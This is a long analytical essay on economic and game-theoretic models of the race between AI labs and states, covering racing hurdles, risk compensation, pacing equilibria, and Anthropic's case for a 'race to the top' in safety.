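According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When the field is larger than the critical market size, the extra resources also make AGI more dangerous. In a smaller field they can make it safer, presumably because firms that expect to gain from AGI want to protect that gain.

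*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap called the "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it makes the race less worthwhile without giving firms a safe way to leave. A firm that drops out still suffers any catastrophe its rivals cause.

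The effect of adding competitors is less certain than the effect of having any at all. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players who push an unsafe activity towards an unknown threshold that, once crossed, may leave no survivors among them. In this model, having at least two competitors creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn has thus found opposite effects of a larger field in two models, which is a reason not to treat "fewer developers is safer" as settled.

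### How delay works in Gan's model

Gan's model of prizes and shared hazard quantifies the two motives. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. That computing power doubles every six months, whatever the lab does.

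Gan measures capability *F* on a scale from 0 to 1. Its speed is

Ḟ = φ(F) · (xK)^½

where *K* is the lab's computing power, *x* is the share it spends on capability research, and φ(*F*) is how well models at that level help with research. Quadrupling the computing power only doubles the speed. But stronger models are better researchers, and by the end of the period the same computing power achieves ten times as much as at the start. A lab that spends half its computing power on capability research finishes in 18 months. The first half of the capability scale takes it about 15 months, and the second half about three.

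The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] · e^(−S)

Here *h* is the danger of using a model of a given strength, which adds up each month. The term *k* is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which adds up with each step in capability. Both shrink as safety knowledge *S* grows. If safety research taught labs nothing, a slower lab would only spend longer with dangerous models, and in Gan's calibration nobody would want to slow down, even under a common rule.

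Each lab in this model accumulates its own safety knowledge, *S*, at a steady rate, from safety research that uses 5 percent of its computing power. None of this knowledge passes to other labs, so they cannot free-ride on it, and something else must make them race.

### The racing hurdle

To find out when a lab will slow down, Gan asks how much one more month of delay reduces the danger. This "value of a month", *V*, is how much the cumulative hazard falls when a lab slows just enough to finish a month later. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, and a fall of 0.01 counts as 1 percent.

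Now suppose one of *N* labs speeds up enough to finish a month sooner. Its own systems account for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard, so this raises the danger to each lab by *V/N*. In return, the lab gets its payoff earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*. It also improves its chance of winning the prize, which is worth κ(N−1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much an early finish improves the odds. The lab is content with its speed when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the racing hurdle, the value a month must reach before a lab will accept the delay:

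V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle has three parts.

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25 |
| Danger that falls on the other labs | (N−1)r | 0.50 |
| Better odds of winning the prize | κ(N−1)π | 7.5 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N−1)π | 8.3 |

Under a common rule, all the labs move together, so none gets ahead and they jointly bear all the danger that their speed creates. Impatience is then their only reason not to delay, so the hurdle is 0.25 percent. A racing lab therefore demands about 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the labs would if they decided together.

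κ describes how much being early matters commercially. In Gan's calibration, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, instead of a third of the time. If that lab waited three months, its chance would fall to about 50 percent under the same formula. Being early helps but doesn't guarantee the prize, and a head start of a few months doesn't grow by itself. The prize view therefore requires a first-mover advantage, but not the compounding lead in the free-riding argument's first premise.

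### What the labs do

The calibration produces very different outcomes depending on which motives the labs have.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
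| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies are judgments from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Other inputs, including the size of the prize, are Gan's assumptions. The 6 percent also requires the labs to stop almost all capability research for years. If they can't delay by more than 12 months, perhaps because someone outside the agreement would overtake them, a common rule still leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

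How much of the race the prize explains depends on which motive is removed first. If speed no longer affects who wins, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and a common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the prize for speed then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The two motives multiply each other, so a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it adds needs a much smaller commercial reward to justify the same speed.

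The result also depends on how dangerous full speed is. When Gan recalibrates the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the prize explains 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second. Its average share is 44 percent, less than the share explained by the danger that falls on others.

That second motive is also free-riding, but on other developers' delay instead of their research. On the prize view, laggards' use of the leader's safety research therefore doesn't cause the race, but restraint is still a public good that developers can free-ride on.

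One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would bring. The share is similar for milder restraint. A lab that cuts to 10 percent achieves 30 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

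By Gan's formulas, the lab that slows down would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1 percent. In Bueno de Mesquita's research, by contrast, as UChicago Harris describes it, competitors respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three evenly matched labs slows a little, its rivals slow too only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

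Adding labs makes each one harder to slow. If the prize stays the same, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. Two labs would devote 11 percent of their computing power to capability research, and four would devote 95 percent, the most the model allows. These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab instead adds its own full hazard, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, although the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

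### Better safety research makes the race faster

Suppose safety research becomes 25 percent more productive at every lab. If the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But more safety knowledge leaves less danger for delay to remove, so the labs gain less from waiting an extra month and raise their capability research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power. As a result, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

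More safety research has a similar effect to better safety research. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Gan uses these figures to argue that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

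The closest this model comes to a leader publishing a useful safety method is an improvement that reaches every lab. On that reading, publication still makes the world safer, because the labs keep at least two thirds of the benefit. But it also helps rivals go faster, a disadvantage to the leader that the free-riding argument leaves out.

Economists call this behaviour risk compensation. The classic claim is that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously. The effect can be much stronger than in Gan's model. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and others in which every company learns of a safety breakthrough. Competition then cancels the whole safety benefit, because companies use the breakthrough to build more capable systems at the old level of risk. The benefit survives if companies are already building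 systems about as capable as they can, since they then have no room to use the breakthrough to add capability. Small safety improvements may therefore do more good when companies are reckless than when they are holding back out of caution.

Even a lab with no competitors may behave like this. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single lab that chooses how capable a system to deploy after outsiders have done the safety work. Under its simplest assumptions, the lab adds so much capability that the chance of catastrophe rises, as long as it thinks life without AI is better than a catastrophe. This is because the lab would not deploy a sufficiently unsafe system at all. Similarly, if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was safe enough to be popular, further safety work greatly reduced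 crashes per flight, because pilots had little to gain from recklessness.

Gan's labs can shorten the takeoff period only from 18 months to 14.6 by going from 50 percent of computing power to the maximum of 95 percent. This limit helps explain why they give back about a third of the safety gain rather than all of it. That share would probably be higher if extra computing power sped them up more.

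### Publishing capability research

In the same model, full spillover of capability findings unexpectedly ends the race. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from a single shared frontier. A lab that speeds up then moves every lab forward equally and gains no advantage over its rivals. It also makes the shared frontier more dangerous, so it can no longer treat most of that danger as somebody else's. Both parts of the gap between racing and a common rule disappear, and the labs slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

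Gan identifies three reasons why real publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that publishes late has a head start in the meantime. Research that a lab keeps private gives it a reason to race again. And published findings reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The result also assumes that labs don't mind paying for research that everyone can use. If they do mind, they may leave capability research to one another, which would slow development further, but for a different reason.

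Still, the direction of the effect supports the earlier point drawn from Montgomery and Lieberman that a leader whose advances leak quickly loses less by waiting. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model when companies deploy AI and find two opposing forces. First-mover advantages make companies deploy too early, particularly when their technologies are similar. But companies may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, and this free-riding makes them deploy later than would maximize their joint profit.

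### What the assumptions build in

The labs in Gan's model can't choose how much safety research to do or use a rival's results, which limits the model's value as evidence against the free-riding argument. The racing outcome shows that a race doesn't require spillover, but spillover could still affect how much safety research labs do. Gan fixed the share of computing power that goes to safety research because serving customers earns the labs nothing in the model. A lab free to choose would move the computing power that serves its customers into safety research, which real companies don't do.

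The estimate that labs give back 26 to 34 percent of a safety gain has the same limitation, because it includes only the safety lost to extra speed. If labs could also cut their own safety research when someone else's improved, as Varian's less motivated builder does, they might give back more.

The importance of the prize is partly an assumption too, because Gan didn't measure how much an early finish improves a company's odds. The calibration starts from labs spending 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, which implies that a month's delay is worth 8.3 percent. Impatience and danger to others account for only 0.75 percent, so Gan sets κ to whatever value makes the prize account for the rest. The calibration would therefore count any other motive for hurrying as commercial competition, including a company's wish to beat a rival country or its belief that it ought to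 get there first because it is more careful than its competitors.

The outcome is also sensitive to how much an early finish improves the odds. If the improvement were half as large, racing labs would spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent instead of 75 percent.

Developers who think the danger is small may move fast even without a prize. Once the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and indifference to others' losses are enough to push the labs past the assumed 50 percent. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although the surveys ask about AI in general and not about a takeoff at full speed. The labs' behaviour depends on how high the people running them believe the risk is. If they believe it is low, persuading them that it is higher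 might slow them down without any change to the prize.

The 50 percent research share may be too low. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), cites one leading lab's accounts, in which at least 73 percent of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The calibration puts that share at 55 percent, including safety research. The 73 percent also includes internal uses, so it isn't a direct measure of capability research. Assuming a 75 percent research share instead of 50 changes the main result very little. The chance of catastrophe under racing becomes 79 percent, and the prize explains 92 percent of the gap when it is counted first.

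The companion paper also gives reason to doubt that a lab must give up its lead to do safety research. It models a single regulated lab that takes the computing power for extra safety research from its customers and leaves capability research alone, so every capability arrives on its original date. If customers can lose at most about two months' worth of services, doing more of the safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous scenario. The lab isn't delayed, though it loses revenue, which may hurt it in other ways. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues rule out this option by letting firms spend only on speed or safety, and Armstrong and colleagues do so by subtracting safety from a team's score. To the extent that real companies can do safety research with resources they would otherwise sell, the race mainly discourages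 them from slowing down and is less of an obstacle to producing safety knowledge.

Gan's racing labs are also identical, and each chooses its speed once, at the start. None is a leader that could give up some of its lead or a laggard deciding whether to catch up, and none can slow down on condition that the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms, by contrast, can change speed during the race.

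## The case that leaders gain from shared safety research and may slow down

A leader may also gain by being careful, although in both accounts so far it loses. A careful company can attract customers and employees, and it should have fewer expensive accidents. If a catastrophe would harm every developer, the leader is safer when rivals copy its safety methods. If the danger is great enough, slowing down can pay even for a company that cares only about profit.

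The simplest argument is that a developer whose model causes an accident faces repairs, lawsuits and lost trust, whatever its rivals do. It can also lose time, as OpenAI did when it paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. But a company can't lose more than everything it has, so the fear of lawsuits gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster that costs ten times its value than one that would just bankrupt it. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm but doesn't think liability is enough, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees because "the incentives do not line up."

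### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy also relies on customers and recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". In the November sequel, he explains how this "race to the top" should work. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages competitors to match those practices. Detailed public reports on risk also help outsiders hold the industry to account.

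Amodei's main evidence is about recruitment. Many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He says that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

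Safety research can help the leader recruit, even when rivals use the research for free. Anthropic can't charge competitors for a method it has published, but it can hire people who admire it for publishing. In the earlier worked example, safety work left the leader with a 60 percent chance of winning, too low to justify the work. If its reputation brought in enough good engineers and customers to raise that chance to 64 percent, it could expect 0.88 × 64 = 56.3, slightly more than the 56 it gets at full speed. It would then do the work even though the laggard copies it.

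This return may not last, because once rivals adopt a practice, recruits no longer have that reason to prefer Anthropic. The company must therefore keep finding new practices. That seems feasible for tests and risk reports but harder for delay, because a rival that matches a delay also gives up time. Amodei also wants legislation to bring about delay.

Rivals sometimes respond quickly. When Anthropic committed in September 2026 to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Sam Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). The Decoder reported that Amodei had earlier cited the publication of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of such influence. Rivals can also follow when a company weakens its commitments, as Williams and Freund feared when Anthropic weakened that policy.

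### Whether the company has to lead

Amodei admits a tension in the strategy. The leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but its lead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore competing on both safety and capabilities, and pushing its rivals to do the same. The strategy is worthwhile only if the safety standards Anthropic spreads do enough good to justify the extra speed, and Mowshowitz considers those standards "woefully inadequate".

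Mowshowitz also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top works from behind, though less powerfully. If so, Anthropic could drop back to second or joint first place and keep some of its influence without pushing the field forward as much. Amodei had already answered this in October. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said experience had repeatedly taught him that the strategy is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. Neither estimates how much influence a company loses by being second, or how much faster its rivals move because it is first.

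Mowshowitz also objects that the recruitment signal may be unreliable. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) criticizes the related defence that a company which can't stop the race can at least run it more safely than its competitors. Soares isn't sure whether this makes it right to build dangerous technology, but argues that a company which takes on that responsibility must do everything it can to change the circumstances. Amodei denies that the "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

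### What Anthropic has given up

Amodei's claim that Anthropic has sacrificed revenue and part of its lead rests on a list he gave in October to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. The list includes supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying its Mythos model, giving 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic has said that its restriction on Chinese-controlled companies costs it "significant short-term revenue".

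Calvin's list of contrary evidence included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, the end of the commitment to pause, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated the call for pacing, and that the company's policy needed the flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have better handled both the bill and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

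Anthropic spent money and lost goodwill on most of these choices. The biological safeguards are a safety practice, and supporting a state law is a way to seek a common rule. Only the Mythos delay clearly gave up time. These choices are therefore better evidence that Anthropic will pay for safety than that it will risk its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing. A company in front may have less to lose from a rule that slows everybody, so its support for one is weak evidence that it would slow down alone.

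### Why a leader may want rivals to copy it

A shared hazard gives the leader a reason other than reputation to spread its methods. In the worked example, the laggard's use of the results was worth 2.4 to the leader, so the leader would gain by spending anything less than that to help the laggard adopt them. The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons, since an accidental detonation anywhere threatens peace everywhere. Yet *Keep your enemies safer* finds that experienced nuclear states have only sometimes shared their safety technology, partly because complex methods are hard to teach without revealing secrets.

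However, a leader's wish to be copied only explains why it would publish what it knows, not why it would give up the time to learn it.

### When pacing pays more than racing

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-maximizing firms would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both face a hazard of disaster that stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

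Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. If they race side by side, their profits grow at rate α − β. If they pace, both advance at speed *g* along the safety threshold, so their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but they face no danger.

For a firm that discounts the future at rate *r*, a profit that starts at 1 and grows at rate *m* forever is worth 1/(*r* − *m*). A constant hazard λ works like extra discounting, because the firm may not survive to earn later profits. The two outcomes are therefore worth

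Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger than the one for racing. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In a real race the hazard may rise over time, so Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant hazard at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual hazard.

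If *g* = 0.5, α − β = 0.10 and time is measured in years, the condition becomes λ ≥ 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Racing raises profit growth from 5 to 10 percent a year, so it is worth more than pacing only if the effective hazard is below 5 percent a year. With a discount rate of 15 percent, pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times if the hazard is 2 percent a year, 10 times if it is 5 percent, and 6.7 times if it is 10 percent.

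The danger required for firms to choose pacing over racing rises with the profits at stake. If profits in a race grew ten times as fast, the hazard would have to reach 0.50, or about a 39 percent chance of disaster each year. Firms in a booming industry may therefore prefer to race even when they believe the danger is considerable. Fudenberg and Koh note that any concern for the rest of society would make pacing easier to support.

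### Why firms may race when both would rather pace

That condition compares what the firms get if both pace with what they get if both race, but it doesn't show which they will do. To work that out, Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, combinations of strategies from which neither firm can gain by changing only its own. They find that pacing is an equilibrium when the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the same number as before. But racing remains an equilibrium too until the hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

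Keep *g* at 0.5 and suppose that α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, so that α − β is still 0.10.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

The higher cutoff is the profit growth a leader loses by slowing down alone. If it slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing, it loses 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. If the rival slows too, each firm regains 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 because its competitor takes less business from it, so the net loss is 0.05. At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to race.

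The width of this middle range is (1 − *g*)β, so it grows with the harm each firm's progress does to the other. Strong competition can therefore trap firms in a race that neither prefers, much as in the account based on the prize. Above 0.15, the danger is so great that a leader at the safety threshold gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader may still race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

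### Letting the laggard catch up

When one firm is ahead, the pacing strategy is for the leader to slow down or pause while the laggard races to catch up. The laggard adds no danger by catching up, because only the leader's capability affects the danger. The laggard also has a reason to hurry, since the leader would be less willing to slow down if the wait were long. In some cases the leader races a little further before pausing.

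In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold with a small lead. It slows to half speed, and the laggard soon catches up. Whether the leader gains by slowing depends on what the laggard does next. The payoffs below are multiples of the leader's initial profit. The payoff for lasting restraint follows from the model's formulas.

| Leader | Laggard | Leader's payoff |
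|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | Races throughout | 0.345 |
| Paces throughout | Races until level, then paces | 0.370 |
| Paces until the laggard is level, then races | Races throughout | 0.340 |

A leader that slows down loses its lead, but it gains overall if the laggard then becomes careful too. In the meantime, the laggard free-rides on the leader's delay. A profit-maximizing leader accepts this because the alternative is a permanent race.

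This is more encouraging than Gan's result for a lab that slows down alone, because here the laggard can reward the leader's restraint by slowing down later. The leader also controls the frontier, so it can lower the danger by waiting, which the firms in the "suicide region" of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cannot do.

Faster safety progress also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that follow the threshold lose less speed. Gan found that better safety research makes labs race faster. Fudenberg and Koh's result is similar, since their pacing firms also turn every improvement in safety into faster development, though they stay within the threshold.

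### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Firms that start level can also hold each other to a safe pace by threatening to race from then on if the other speeds up. The threat is weaker if a firm can't see what its rival has built. Fudenberg and Koh study a version in which a new model stays secret for a fixed time before its developer deploys it. With *g* = 0.5 and a six-month lag, a firm that secretly races gets a head start worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. The rival may then race too, but it can't close the gap.

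Pacing can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.06 beyond the safety threshold, the formulas imply that pacing holds only if the lag is about a year or less. At a hazard of 0.10, it can hold with a lag of almost six years. It holds at any lag if the hazard is 0.15 or more, but can't hold at all if the hazard is below 0.05. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators.

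### Who pays for the safety research

Fudenberg and Koh's model can't show whether rivals' use of safety research discourages a leader from doing it, because neither firm in the model spends anything to raise the safety threshold. The threshold rises at the same speed whether they race or pause. The model does show when a leader would accept delay, assuming somebody else produces the safety knowledge that makes delay worthwhile.

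Suppose instead that *g* depended on the firms' own research. Each firm would gain from a faster-rising threshold whichever firm did the research, so each might leave the work to the other, as in Varian's model. If both then did less research, *g* would fall and the hazard needed to sustain pacing would rise. For example, if *g* were 0.2 instead of 0.5, joint pacing would be worthwhile only at an effective hazard of at least 0.08, rather than 0.05. Free-riding on research could therefore make a leader less willing to wait.

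### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader might also get something in return for sharing its research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a bargain between two states in which the leader shares some of its older discoveries and the laggard agrees not to compete for the most powerful technology.

In each period of the model, a state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown level of knowledge, one state will reach "transformative AI", which gives it a lasting benefit and imposes a lasting cost on the other. Under the bargain, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, the race begins.

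Both states can gain when the leader shares its technology with the laggard. The leader is sure to arrive first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it. This also reduces accidents, because only the leader tries out new designs and it shares only those it has already tested.

If everyday advances in AI are not very valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind may take the deal or give up. If they are valuable enough to keep even a distant laggard in the race, the deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only when the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing.

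Higher stakes can make this bargain easier, because a leader with more to lose will give up more to avoid a race. When Stafford and Trager lower the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader won't share, no matter how large or small the gap is.

Cash may not work as well as shared technology. While a laggard accepts payments and does no research, the leader pulls further ahead. Eventually the laggard can't threaten to race, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race if the leader breaks its promise. Some of these bargains hold even if the laggard could do research in secret, particularly when accidents do a lot of damage or transformative AI is far away.

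This challenges the free-riding argument's fourth premise, that rivals do not repay the leader, because here the laggard repays it by staying out of the race. But the leader can only trade knowledge it can withhold, so it can't offer safety methods that it has already published or that have leaked. Stafford and Trager also leave investment in safety out of the model, though they expect a leader without a competitor to feel less pressure to cut corners.

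### States that would rather stop

A leader and a laggard might both prefer a moratorium even if neither shares anything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause and maximize safety. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant fields. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk, but pausing makes it less likely to win if its rival races.

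The result depends mainly on *C*, the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It also depends on the size of the leader's advantage, how much worse losing is than winning, and how uncertain the technology is. The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty. The frontrunner in the bottom row has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

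| | Both race | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched states | C below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| One clear frontrunner | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Never | Above 3.6 |

For evenly matched states, a moratorium can hold once *C*, the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of a safe win, reaches 1.6. But each state must trust the other to pause unless *C* exceeds 8.9. Trust is less important when one state has a clear lead, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does once *C* passes 1.4. Until *C* reaches 3.6, however, the laggard uses the pause to try to overtake. Its role is the same as that of the laggard in Fudenberg and Koh's model, except that here each state chooses only once, so the laggard never pauses in return for the leader's restraint.

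A smaller prize for winning also makes a moratorium easier to sustain. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 percent of the winner's benefit, evenly matched states can sustain a moratorium when *C* is only 0.8. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they left out repeated moves, additional states and domestic politics, and that a moratorium could fail in practice because nobody can verify it.

States act on what they believe *C* to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost has been rising since 2023, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, although they think the room for a moratorium is still limited. However, Grech reported that in September 2026 President Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the premise behind it a "sick conspiracy". A government with this view sees a large prize for winning and little danger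 in racing. In the model, both states race under those conditions.

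## Whether an early AI lead compounds

The race models mostly assume how much a leader loses by waiting. Gan set the value of a head start to match an assumed level of racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives one payoff to the country that builds AGI first and another to the country that comes second. The first premise of the free-riding argument is that a lead compounds, so the argument needs more than a reward for arriving first.

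People who believe an early AI lead compounds usually point to one or more of five mechanisms: the leader's AI speeds up its research, its revenue buys more computing power, its users supply data, talented people want to work for it, and its customers find it hard to leave.

### Months and points

A company's lead in capability can grow while its lead in months stays the same. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and scores 110 on a test of capability, while a laggard scores 100. If both gain 10 points every six months, neither lead changes. But suppose better models speed up AI research, so that each company's gains double every six months, from 10 points to 20, then 40, and so on. The leader has already made its 10-point gain, so it reaches 410 in two years. The laggard follows the same path six months behind and reaches 250, which widens the gap from 10 points to 160. If only the leader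 speeds up and the laggard keeps gaining 10 points every six months, the lead grows in both points and months.

| Size of the lead | Both grow steadily | Both speed up | Only the leader speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 points, 6 months | 10 points, 6 months | 10 points, 6 months |
| After one year | 10 points, 6 months | 40 points, 6 months | 50 points, 9 months |
| After two years | 10 points, 6 months | 160 points, 6 months | 270 points, 16.5 months |

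When both companies speed up, the lead in points becomes 16 times as large, but the laggard still reaches every level six months after the leader. If the leader pauses for three months, its lead shrinks from six months to three and is still three months two years later.

The growing gap in points matters if the prize goes to whoever can overpower everybody else, because a six-month lead could then become decisive without getting any longer. If the prize goes to whoever first reaches a certain level, only the length of the lead in months matters.

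The lead also grows in months only if the laggard progresses more slowly from each level than the leader did. This could happen if the leader has already taken the best staff, chips and customers. But the laggard could also progress faster, because it can copy what the leader had to discover.

### What happened to pioneers in other markets

Technology, scarce resources and switching costs can protect a pioneer. In AI, these would be research methods, chips and engineers, and users' habits, respectively. Montgomery and Lieberman also list disadvantages of going first besides free-riding. Followers can wait to see what customers want, and can adopt a new technology when it replaces the old one. Established companies are often slow to change what has worked for them.

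Golder and Tellis's 47 percent failure rate for pioneers comes from about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Earlier studies relied on surveys of surviving companies, in which a successful latecomer might describe itself as the pioneer. Golder and Tellis instead identified who came first from material published when each market was young. They found that the average pioneer had about 10 percent of its market. The companies that led during the markets' early growth did much better, and had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

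This is a reason to doubt that customers and brand recognition will protect an AI leader for long. It is weaker evidence about a lead in research, because these products did not help design their successors.

### Revenue, data, talent and customers

Revenue can support a lead because better models earn more money, which buys the computing power to train still better ones. Benjamin Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic spent much of the money on computing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

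Anthropic's growth then slowed. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, but Fortune reported in November 2026 that quarterly growth had fallen from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but if the lead were compounding, the growth rate should hold steady or rise. Anthropic also made an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so each dollar of revenue may have been buying less computing power.

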